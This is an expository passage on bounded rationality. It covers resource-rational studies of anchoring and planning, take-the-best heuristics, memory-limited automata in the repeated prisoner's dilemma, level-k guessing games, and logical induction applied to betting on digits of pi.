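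The percentages are harder to interpret, because the actual departure time on each trial was partly a matter of chance, and even an ideal forecaster's predictions would vary less than the departures did. Part of the shortfall from 100 per cent would therefore appear without any anchoring. This does not explain the differences between rounds, because the order of the bus routes was independent of the costs. But those differences show only that people take more care when errors cost more and less care when time costs more. Lieder and colleagues point out that, with two levels of each cost, they cannot distinguish fine adjustment from a switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating. The stakes were also tiny. In the first experiment 100 points were worth one cent, so participants may have cared more about finishing early than about any cost the experimenters set.

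### Planning a route through hidden rewards

To test whether people also direct their thought to the right places, psychologists have used a game that makes planning visible. Participants move a spider through a web in three steps and collect the reward at each point they reach. Every reward is −10, −5, 5 or 10, with equal probability, and stays hidden until the participant clicks on it. Each click causes a three-second delay. A click stands for a thought about a possible future, and a computer can calculate which clicks are worth the delay and when to stop.

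In the first of four experiments, participants scored on average 0.92 points less per round than the best possible strategy could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. The best strategy is mostly to explore whichever route looks most promising so far, and 81.5 per cent of participants' clicks followed that rule, compared with 51.7 per cent of random clicks.

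In the second experiment, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses could occur. The best strategy was to check the start of every route when only the first step could hold them, and to follow one route to its end before looking at another when only the last step could. Different groups of participants changed their clicking to match. This result supports the view that people fit their planning to the environment, and would be hard to explain with a single fixed rule of thumb.

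The third experiment allowed participants to click anywhere in the web. When the largest rewards lay at the end, most participants started there and worked backwards. When the rewards were similar everywhere, there was no advantage in looking at the first step before the second, but participants strongly preferred to start with the first. They looked at a point only after looking at the one before it 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best strategy. Adding this preference to the model improved its predictions considerably. The preference did little harm to participants' scores, and it may reflect the extra effort of imagining a journey out of order, but the researchers had not predicted it.

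### Running a farm on another planet

The web is small enough for people to do nearly as well as possible. In *Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit*, Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues (2020) gave people a harder task, managing a simulated farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm to target values by changing inputs such as nutrients and pesticides. Each input could affect several measures, and the measures affected one another. The score combined the final distance from the target with a small penalty for using inputs, so lower scores were better.

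The median score of the 111 participants in the analysis was 116.0. An optimal controller, which calculates the whole sequence of inputs in advance, had a median of 4.7, while doing nothing scored 514.8. Participants typically changed two inputs at a time, while the optimal controller changed four, and they varied the size of their changes from round to round much more than the controller did.

Prystawski and colleagues compared the optimal controller with models of limited minds. In one model, people look only one step ahead. In another, they attend to only some of the connections between variables, and two more models combine these limits. The researchers estimated that one of the limited models best describes more than 97 per cent of people, while the optimal controller best describes about 1 per cent.

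This is strong evidence that people plan with limited foresight or attention, but much weaker evidence that they make the best use of either. The only other models tested were one that picks variables at random and one that does nothing. The researchers also estimated separately for each participant how much effort attention takes. Participants whose actions best fitted limited attention had a median score of 112.0, against 161.6 for those who best fitted planning one step ahead. Perhaps planning takes the second group more effort, or perhaps they would have done better to ignore some of the variables and look further ahead. Prystawski and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment does not show which is right. They also predicted, using a model that limits both attention and planning, that participants would do better on a set of easier starting positions, with a median of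 about 138 instead of 170. The actual medians were 117.3 and 116.4.

### Choosing by a single cue

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple rules that use little information and computation. They ask in which environments each rule works well, and they call this fit between rule and environment ecological rationality. They do not try to derive the rules from an optimum.

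Their best-known rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Someone might use it to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. She knows facts about the cities that can serve as cues, such as whether each has a team in the top football league. The validity of a cue is the proportion of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities where it points to one and not the other. For the football cue this was 0.87. The rule works as follows:

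1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If only one city has it, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise move on to the next most valid cue.
4. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

The rule never weighs cues against each other. If one city has a football team and the other doesn't, it makes no difference that the other has a university and a fast train line. In some environments this loses no accuracy. Suppose the right way to judge the cities is to add up points for the cues, with 8 for the first, 4 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. Each cue is worth more than all the later ones combined, so take-the-best always agrees with the full sum. If the points are 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, and the rule will sometimes be wrong.

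In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on 20 real data sets, on subjects from house prices to the sleep of mammals. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every cue, and with tallying, which counts the cues for and against with equal weight. They fitted each method to half of the data, then tested it on each half.

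| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the first half of the data best but predicted the second half worst. The simple rule predicted the second half more accurately and took less effort, whereas resource-rational analysis usually treats a simple rule as giving up some accuracy to save effort.

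### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Using a cue requires estimating how much it matters, and an estimate from little data can do more harm than leaving the cue out. Suppose a garden adds 2,000 dollars to the price of a house, and a forecaster estimates this effect by comparing pairs of houses with and without gardens. Each comparison is right on average, but chance differences between the houses give it a typical error of 3,000 dollars. In thousands of dollars, an estimate from one comparison has an expected squared error of 3² = 9, while ignoring gardens gives a squared error of only 2² = 4. Averaging two comparisons reduces the expected squared error to 4.5, which is still worse than ignoring gardens. Averaging three reduces it to 3, and using the cue becomes worthwhile.

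Statisticians use the term variance for the first kind of error, which comes from the accidents of a small sample, and bias for the second, which remains however much data there is. Take-the-best reduces variance but introduces some bias. It still has to learn the order of the cues, but this can be quick. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Simsek and Buckmann (2015) showed by mathematical analysis and on real data that a few examples bring substantial progress in learning rules that use a single cue, go through cues in order or count them.

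The garden example also shows the limits of this argument. A third forecaster multiplies the estimate from one comparison by 4/13, or about 0.3. Her expected squared error is 2.8, which is lower than both 9 and 4. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found a similar result for whole rules. They built a family of statistical methods with regression at one end and take-the-best or tallying at the other, and in all their simulations a method in between did best. They concluded that, if computation is unlimited, giving a cue less weight is better than discarding it. The comparison with regression therefore shows that regression makes poor use of small samples, not that an ideal reasoner would ignore cues. But the right multiplier depends on the size of the effect and of the errors, which the forecaster does not know. Someone who has to act without that knowledge may still do well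 to leave the cue out.

The two approaches are closer than their advocates sometimes suggest. A resource-rational analysis that included the time, effort or money needed to look up and combine cues could recommend take-the-best, and the psychologist Arndt Bröder found that more people follow the rule when they have to pay for each cue. The remaining disagreement is about method. Gigerenzer holds that in most real situations nobody knows enough to calculate an optimum, so researchers should test rules against each other. Lieder and Griffiths want a way to predict which procedure people will use in a new situation, which a list of heuristics does not provide by itself.

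### Whether the costs explain too much

If a modeller can freely choose how much effort each kind of thinking takes, any behaviour can be modelled as the best use of limited thought. The modeller can explain why someone ignores a fact, or dwells on it, by adjusting the effort needed to consider it. In the same way, the observer could pair the mouse's behaviour with any reward, given a suitable planner. Lieder and Griffiths' fifth step makes the worry more pressing, because in it researchers revise their assumptions about the mind when the predictions fail.

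The reply is that limits on thought must be estimated from evidence other than the behaviour they explain. Suppose the traveller takes the taxi on 73 per cent of rainy mornings. With an even default, this fixes β at 0.2. If the fare then falls from 20 to 5, the taxi is worth 90 against 70 for the bus, and with the same β she should take it on 98 per cent of rainy mornings. If she takes it on only 80 per cent, the model with that β is wrong. To claim instead that her β has changed, a modeller needs independent evidence, such as a second job that leaves her tired.

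By this standard the evidence is uneven. The anchoring experiments set the costs in advance but tested only the direction of the effects. The planning experiments estimated the cost of a click from people's behaviour, but that estimate alone could not account for how people changed strategy when the rewards moved. In the farm task, researchers fitted the costs to each person's behaviour. Records of online chess provide a test outside the laboratory. Players spend longer on positions where further computation would improve the move more, and researchers can measure that improvement without using the players' thinking times.

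Some behaviour is hard to explain by any cost of thinking. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Both groups reported that their views had become more extreme. People trying to save effort could have ignored the evidence and kept their old opinions. A defender of the optimisation model could suggest that people want to stay loyal to their side as well as to be right, but this explanation changes the assumed end, not the cost of thinking, and it needs its own evidence.

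People can also think too much. In one kind of experiment, participants watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether more are going left or right, and try to earn as many points as they can in a limited time. A participant who thinks for another second gives up the points they could have earned in that second, which the experimenter can calculate. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in such experiments gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most points. Perhaps they dislike making mistakes more than the points justify. A researcher could test this by estimating the strength of that dislike from people's behaviour under one set of payoffs, then using the estimate to predict how long the same people will watch the dots under another.

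## How limited memory changes the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two optimisers meet, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, so one player's limits affect both. By contrast, the rain doesn't depend on whether the traveller takes the bus, and the alien farm did not change its rules in response to the people running it.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect.

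| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the player, 4 for the partner |
| Player defects | 4 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 each |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Both players get 1, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

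Now suppose that they play ten rounds, see each other's moves after each one and add up their payoffs. Players who can reason through all ten rounds, and who expect the same of each other, defect in every round, even though the threat of retaliation seems to give them a reason to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so both defect in it. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens, cooperating in round nine can't win cooperation in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round. They get 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would get by cooperating throughout.

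Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Algorithmic Rationality* that people in experiments quite often cooperate throughout the repeated game, and that it is hard to call them irrational when they do much better than players who always defect.

### Strategies as small machines

A complete strategy for ten rounds specifies a move for every sequence of moves the partner might have made so far. There are 1,023 such sequences, so the formula in *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives 2¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with 308 digits. Game theorists have therefore asked what happens if players can use only simple strategies, and they often measure simplicity by the size of a finite automaton.

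A finite automaton is a very simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule determines the next state from the current one and the partner's last move. Its current state is its only memory. The "grim" strategy takes two states. The automaton cooperates in the first until the partner defects, then moves to the second and defects for ever. Tit for tat, which cooperates in round one and then copies the partner's previous move, also takes two states.

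Against a partner playing the grim strategy, a player's total payoff depends on when she first defects. After that, the partner defects in every round, so she does best to defect too.

| First defection | Total over ten rounds | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Round 5 | 21 | 5 |
| Round 9 | 29 | 9 |
| Round 10 | 31 | 10 |
| Never | 30 | 1 |

The only way to score more than 30 is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This takes ten states because the automaton receives the same input in every round while both players cooperate, so it can track the round only through its state. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

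A player with nine states or fewer can therefore do no better against a grim partner than to cooperate in every round. If both players have this limit, two grim automata are in equilibrium and earn 30 each. The limit must allow at least two states, because an automaton with one state cannot retaliate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the limit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

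*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives this simple version of a result by Abraham Neyman, a game theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Neyman's own paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), allows much larger machines. He restates the theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. It applies to any whole number k, provided the number of rounds, n, is large enough. If the limit on each automaton's states is between n^(1/k) and n^k, there is an equilibrium in which both players average within 1/k of the payoff for constant cooperation. When k is 10, each averages at least 2.9 per round, even if the machines have far more states than they need to count the rounds.

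The players in these equilibria choose their automata at random, with carefully set probabilities, and the automata are far more complicated than grim. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such results usually rely on a pattern of moves so complex that an automaton needs all its computing power to follow it, and that noise would make the pattern collapse. Halpern and Pass also doubt that such complicated strategies explain why people cooperate.

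The memory limit has no effect if the machines are large enough. Neyman shows that when the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, the equilibria are the same as for unlimited players. In the ten-round game, a machine with 1,023 states can play any strategy, because it has one state for each sequence of moves its partner could have made before any round. Defection in every round is then again the only equilibrium outcome.

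### When every state has a price

Neyman limits players' memory but gives them no reason to use less than the limit allows. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) instead has players prefer to keep fewer states, and every state they keep counts, whether or not they use it. His game repeats forever, and each payoff is 1 less than in the table above. Each player cares first about the average payoff and uses the number of states only to break ties, so any gain in average payoff, however small, outweighs any number of extra states.

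Even this penalty on states prevents a pair of grim automata from being in equilibrium. Both cooperate for ever, so neither uses its defecting state, and each player can reduce the penalty by removing it. But a machine without that state cooperates unconditionally, so the other player does better by defecting. The same happens with tit for tat. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that degenerate when nobody uses them regularly.

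Players can still threaten each other if the states that carry out the threat are also in normal use. Suppose two players take turns to defect while the other cooperates, so that each averages 2. Each player's machine has a defecting state, which it leaves only when the partner cooperates, and a cooperating state, which it leaves after one round. A partner who refuses to cooperate when it is her turn faces defection until she does, and averages only 1. The defecting state is in use every other round, so neither player gains by dropping it. Rubinstein proves that in his model players either defect for ever or settle into a cycle in which exactly one of them defects in each round, so they cannot average 3 each.

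This conclusion depends on a strict definition of equilibrium, under which neither player would want to change machines at any stage of the game. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) requires only that neither player would want a different machine at the start, which makes cooperation possible. For example, suppose both machines defect in round one, cooperate from then on, and return to the defecting state for one round if the partner betrays them. A player who always defects against such a machine alternates between 1 and 4, an average of 2.5, while constant cooperation brings 3. Both machines use the defecting state in round one, so a player could not have left it out from the beginning. But she could drop it after round one, so Rubinstein's stricter definition excludes this pair.

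### Games without an equilibrium

Halpern and Pass let players choose any computer program, and they let the modeller decide which kinds of computation lower a player's utility. If using memory lowers it, tit for tat can be an equilibrium strategy even when both players know how many rounds there will be. A player facing tit for tat can gain only by defecting in the last round, which requires her to count the rounds. If each round matters 10 per cent less to her than the one before, the extra 1 from defecting in the last round is worth 0.39 to her at the start of a ten-round game, and less than 0.01 at the start of a fifty-round game. In a long enough game, even a small loss of utility from counting is therefore larger than the gain.

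This explanation of cooperation is simpler than Neyman's, but it works only if copying the partner's last move carries no penalty. If copying were also penalised, each player would avoid the penalty by cooperating unconditionally, and Rubinstein's difficulty would return.

Penalising computation can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1 point and the loser loses 1, and in the ordinary game's equilibrium each player chooses all three moves with equal probability. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 point for using a program that makes a fixed choice and 2 for using one that chooses at random. Before these penalties, some fixed choice does at least as well as a random one against any opponent, so with the penalties a player who chooses at random would always do better to switch to a fixed choice. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them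 would do better to switch to a different one.

When no equilibrium exists, we cannot predict what the players will do by assuming that both optimise. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) reports that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the relevant probabilities are computable. Halpern and Pass also suggest looking for near-equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a little by changing programs.

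Their framework also has the opposite problem. A modeller can turn any pair of computable strategies into an equilibrium by setting a large enough penalty for switching programs. Halpern and Pass admit this and answer that people do keep to strategies they know are not the best, because changing is too much trouble. That may be true, but as with the effort of thinking in the last section, it explains a particular choice only if we can measure the trouble separately from the choice.

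### How many steps ahead people think

Backward induction also requires many steps of reasoning about the other player, and people may stop early. Economists have studied this in a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, nobody has a reason to go above 44, and then nobody has a reason to go above 30. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

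In level-k models, players stop after a certain number of steps of reasoning. A level-0 player picks 50, because it is either the average of random guesses or an obvious number. A level-1 player expects the others to pick 50 and picks two-thirds of that, about 33. A level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in four groups, for a prize of about 13 dollars a round. In the first round, the average guess was 36.7, and almost half of the guesses were near 33 or 22. Nobody picked 0, the equilibrium. The best guess was about 25, so someone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps.

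The model also fits when the rules change. When the multiplier is one half instead of two-thirds, the steps from 50 are 25 and 12.5, and almost half of the guesses were again near one of them. When it is four-thirds, most guesses were above 50, as the model predicts. This is better evidence than a fit to one version of the game, because the model keeps the same starting point of 50 in every version.

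Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Guesses fell towards 0 as people started from a lower average each round. Nagel found that the most common guess remained about two steps below the previous round's average, so the fall doesn't show that people were learning to think further ahead. Most changes fitted a simple rule of adjusting in whichever direction would have been better last time.

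We cannot tell from these results how many steps people can take. A person who picks 22 may have reached her limit, or she may be able to reason to 0 but expect the others to stop at 33. In the second case, her guess is the best reply to an accurate view of other people's limits.

We can apply the same steps to the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a level-0 player is grim, a level-1 player defects from round ten, a level-2 player defects from round nine, and so on. Two players at the same level k each earn 30 − 2k, which is 26 at level 2 and 10 at level 10, where they complete the backward induction. Each level is a best reply to the one below it, but when both players move up a level, each earns 2 less.

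### Who gains from a limit, and who chose the machine

When no other players are involved, a tighter memory limit cannot help an agent, except by saving resources, because with more memory it could still carry out every policy it could carry out with less. In a game, the limit can help by changing what the partner does. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) contrasts this case, where players cooperate because they lack computing power, with the more familiar ones where that lack prevents agents from doing what is morally best.

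The limit can help even if only one player has it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), using memory reduces one player's payoff but not the other's. If the deduction is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player who faces it plays tit for tat and the other cooperates until the last round, then defects. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, the tit-for-tat player gets 27 before the deduction and the other gets 31. Two unlimited players would get 10 each.

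This benefit depends on the players having something to gain from each other. In matching pennies, where one player wins whatever the other loses, having much less memory than the opponent is only a disadvantage. Neyman's survey describes how a player with an exponentially larger automaton can find the pattern in the opponent's play and eventually win every round. If the difference in size is smaller, the player with the larger automaton gains little or nothing in the long run.

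The theory also assumes that each player picks a best reply from the possible automata without effort. Even with the starting state fixed, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to build a nine-state automaton for the prisoner's dilemma. Rubinstein states that he leaves out the effort of computing the best rule. Halpern and Pass likewise leave out the effort of finding the best program, and they defend this for players who have enough experience of the game to know how each program performs.

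A player who could search all those machines could also keep track of ten rounds. She would want to override her automaton and defect in round ten, so the simple version of Neyman's result holds only if she can't. That condition suits a tournament where programmers submit small programs and can't control them afterwards. It is much less realistic for two people playing in person, who can count the rounds themselves. Limited depth of reasoning, or doubt about how far the partner will reason, is a more plausible explanation of their cooperation.

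The programmers are in a similar position to the designer looking for a bounded-optimal program, except that each one's environment now contains the other's program. The best program for a given machine depends on what the other programmer submits, so neither can work out which is best without a view about what that will be.

*Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a simulation in which automata competed under survival of the fittest. The population defected frequently at first but came to cooperate. When larger machines were penalised, cooperation broke down, much as one would expect from Rubinstein's argument. Cooperation often survived a penalty for switching states, perhaps because cooperating machines seldom need to switch.

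## How to bet on an unknown digit of pi

The players in the last section were uncertain about each other. People can also be uncertain about facts that depend on nobody's choices, and that they could settle just by thinking. Suppose a ticket costs 0.80 and pays 10 if a certain remote digit of pi is a 7. The bettor doesn't know the digit, so she gives each of its ten possible values a probability of 0.1. If she buys the ticket blind, she gains on average

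0.1 × 10 − 0.80 = 0.20.

She could also compute the digit first and buy only if it is a 7. Leaving aside the cost of computing, this gains her

0.1 × (10 − 0.80) = 0.92.

The difference is 0.72, so she should compute the digit only if that costs less than 0.72.

| What she does | Average gain if computing costs 0.50 | Average gain if computing costs 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the ticket | 0 | 0 |
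| Buys blind | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Computes, then buys if the digit is a 7 | 0.42 | −0.08 |

This advice seems sensible, and it relies on the same value of computation as the chess program. But it does not follow from the standard theory, as Leonard Savage pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In Savage's own theory, published in 1954, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. The digits of pi follow from things the bettor already accepts, so the theory requires her to be certain of every digit. To comply, she would have to compute the digit even if that cost more than the prize. Savage, quoted by the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, asked whether the theory could make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would lead to paradox.

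### Why probability leaves no room for doubt

Probability theory requires logical omniscience because of a basic law. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this law to the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a mathematical truth holds in every possible case. A person who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same reasoning she must give 7 a probability of 0. The bettor's probability of 0.1 breaks the law in both cases, as did the chess program's estimates of moves whose results the rules already determined.

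Her doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, which she can reduce by computation alone. She can't work out by thinking which side of a coin under a cup is up. She has to lift the cup, and can then use Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs. Bayes' rule doesn't help her with the digit, because it assumes she already knows every mathematical truth, and under that assumption she learns nothing by computing the digit.

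The same difficulty arises in science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. Physicists took this as strong evidence for the new theory. But a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have updated its confidence in every possible theory as soon as the old observations came in, so it could have learned nothing from Einstein's calculation.

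The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about betting. Someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses her money however things turn out. Our bettor is vulnerable to one. If a bookmaker has computed the digit and found a 3, he can sell her the ticket for 0.80, and she loses 0.80 in every logically possible case. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. This weakens the argument considerably, since losing to someone who has done a long computation seems no more irrational than losing to someone who has looked under the cup.

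### Weaker standards

Hacking responded in 1967 by applying the laws of probability to what a person knows, not to everything that follows from it. On his account, a statement is possible for someone unless she knows that it is false. She may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B. The bettor can then give each value of the digit a probability of 0.1. Her ten probabilities must add up to 1 because she knows that exactly one value is right. Once she has computed the digit, she must give that value a probability of 1 and the others 0.

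This permits her doubt but does little to determine how much doubt she should have. Probabilities of 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each other digit also add up to 1, so Hacking's standard permits a bettor to pay 9 for the ticket.

I. J. Good, who proposed Type II rationality, had discussed the problem in 1950 and later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a person thinks. If a rough computation shows the bettor that the digit is either a 6 or a 7, her probability for 7 rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the ticket becomes worth 5 to her, although she has observed nothing new. Good's idea describes how a chess player analyses a position, but it lacks a rule for what the probabilities should be at each stage.

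Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane accept that people break the laws of probability and measure how badly they do so. Their measures compare the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee with the amounts at stake. In a simple version, a ticket on the correct digit pays 10, and the bettor will buy or sell a ticket on any digit for 1. If the digit is 3, a bookmaker can buy the ticket on 3 from her for 1 and collect 10. She loses 9 of the 10 at stake, so her score is 0.9. If she narrows the digit down to 2 or 3 and prices those two tickets at 5 each, her score falls to 0.5.

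But someone who priced all ten tickets at 5 would also score 0.5, although she would pay 50 for a set of tickets that can only bring in 10. On this version of the measure, she does better than the bettor who sensibly gives each digit one chance in ten. A score based on guaranteed losses does not distinguish ignorance of a hard computation from a failure to add up ten numbers. To separate the two, a standard has to include how hard it is to find the bets that exploit the mistake.

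### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues do this by limiting the bookmaker's computing power. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, which works as follows:

1. Every day, a slow but reliable process adds to a list of proven theorems. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical sentence. A ticket on a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at the stated price.
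3. Traders, which are computer programs, look at the prices so far and place orders. A trader must work in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
4. To value a trader's holdings, consider every way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits the theorems proven so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed limit on any such labelling, but can rise above every limit as the days pass.
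5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

Suppose a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" costs 0.50 every day and the proof appears on day 20. A trader who buys one ticket a day has risked at most 10 by then, and from that day on makes 0.50 on every ticket. The trader can make unlimited profit with a limited possible loss, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If tickets on the ten possible values of a digit cost 0.08 each, it can buy the whole set for 0.80. The set is worth 1 once the list of theorems establishes that exactly one value is right. Such traders force the prices to match the logical relations between sentences.

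The criterion allows limited losses. A trader might contain a table of the first thousand digits of pi and profit from each digit the reasoner has priced wrongly. But its profit is limited because the table is finite, so this trader does not exploit the market. The reasoner therefore doesn't need to know every fact that some trader contains, which is how the criterion avoids de Finetti's demand for omniscience.

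### What happens to the price of a 7

Garrabrant and colleagues use an extremely fast-growing function to choose remote positions in the digits of pi. The nth sentence is "the digit at the nth chosen position is a 7". Each sentence is quick to write down, but as n grows, checking it soon takes far longer than any trader has.

Suppose that on day n the ticket on the nth sentence always costs 0.08, the same price per unit of prize as the bettor's ticket. A trader can buy one, wait until someone has computed the digit, then buy that day's ticket and wait again. One ticket in ten pays 1, so the trader gains 0.02 per ticket on average. It holds only one unsettled ticket at a time, and its profit grows without limit. If the price were always 0.12, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 0.10 as n grows.

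This argument assumes that no fast trader can pick out positions where 7s are unusually common or rare. The assumption is plausible but unproven, and mathematicians have not even shown that 7s make up a tenth of pi's digits in the long run. If a fast trader could find such a pattern, the prices would have to reflect it.

The price of each sentence also converges. If it fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy below 0.40, sell above 0.60 and gain at least 0.20 each time. The price approaches 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 if its negation is. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove the sentence, the price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. These limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so the reasoner's beliefs approach the coherence that Savage's theory requires from the start.

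Eventual coherence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 once it found a proof, and its prices for provable sentences would all be right in the end. A logical inductor does better because it can anticipate proofs. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. One can prove this for each input by running the program, which might take a day for the first input, ten days for the second and a hundred for the third. The claims themselves are quick to write down. If their prices stayed below 0.99, a trader could keep buying tickets that always pay 1, so from some day onwards the inductor prices the nth claim above 0.99 by day n, however long the proof would take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven formulas after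 checking enough of the earlier ones.

### Finding the prices, and how long it takes

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each a budget to limit its losses, and combines more of them every day into one large trader. It then finds prices that limit the combined trader's gain, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The limit is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the total gain never exceeds 1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so none can.

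Such prices exist only because traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50". The sentence is true if its price is below 0.50 and false otherwise, so a trader should buy below 0.50 and sell at 0.50 or above. A trader that switched abruptly at 0.50 would trade at every price. A trader that moves smoothly from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price.

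The price of a provable sentence approaches 1, but no program can calculate how long this takes. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, and give a day after which the price must be above that level if the sentence is provable. We could then determine whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after each of those days, for levels closer and closer to 1. An unprovable sentence's price settles below 1, so we would eventually find it too low and know that the sentence has no proof. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can determine provability for every sentence.

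The result about remote digits has a similar limitation. The price of a 7 eventually gets close to 0.10, but the inductor may set absurd prices for the first billion remote digits. The algorithm is also very slow because it searches for prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run. That method's basic idea, weighting the predictions of many experts by their accuracy and simplicity, is now common in machine learning.

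The algorithm also has no mechanism for selecting which question to work on. Nobody can make it concentrate on one digit, and it doesn't compare the benefit of a computation with the resources it uses. It therefore explains why a good reasoner would price the ticket at about 1, but it doesn't answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking.

### From belief to choice

An agent might take a logical inductor's prices as its probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer reject this approach in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) because it requires the agent to estimate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A program's choice is itself a mathematical fact, so asking what would follow from a different choice is like asking what would follow if the digit were a 7 when it is a 3.

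Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the problem using a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and otherwise pays 0. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If the program will choose the first option, the second is worth 1, so the agent should take the second. If the program will choose the second, that option is worth 0, so the agent should take the first. No agent can therefore both know its choice and choose what is best given that knowledge. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the example extreme, but it resembles ordinary games in which players try to predict each other.

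Their agent faces a long series of choices and learns only from the rewards it actually gets. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has access to a set of hypotheses, for instance all programs that run within some time limit. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

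- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to test it infinitely often by following its advice. The hypothesis's record, which is the total of rewards minus promises in these tests, must fall without limit.

Suppose in each round the agent can keep 0.08 or spend it on a ticket that pays 1 if a remote digit of pi is a 7. The table shows the average record of three hypotheses, assuming the agent can't predict the digits.

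| Hypothesis | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after a million tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Buy the ticket | 0.099 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Buy the ticket | 0.15 | 0.10 | −50,000 |

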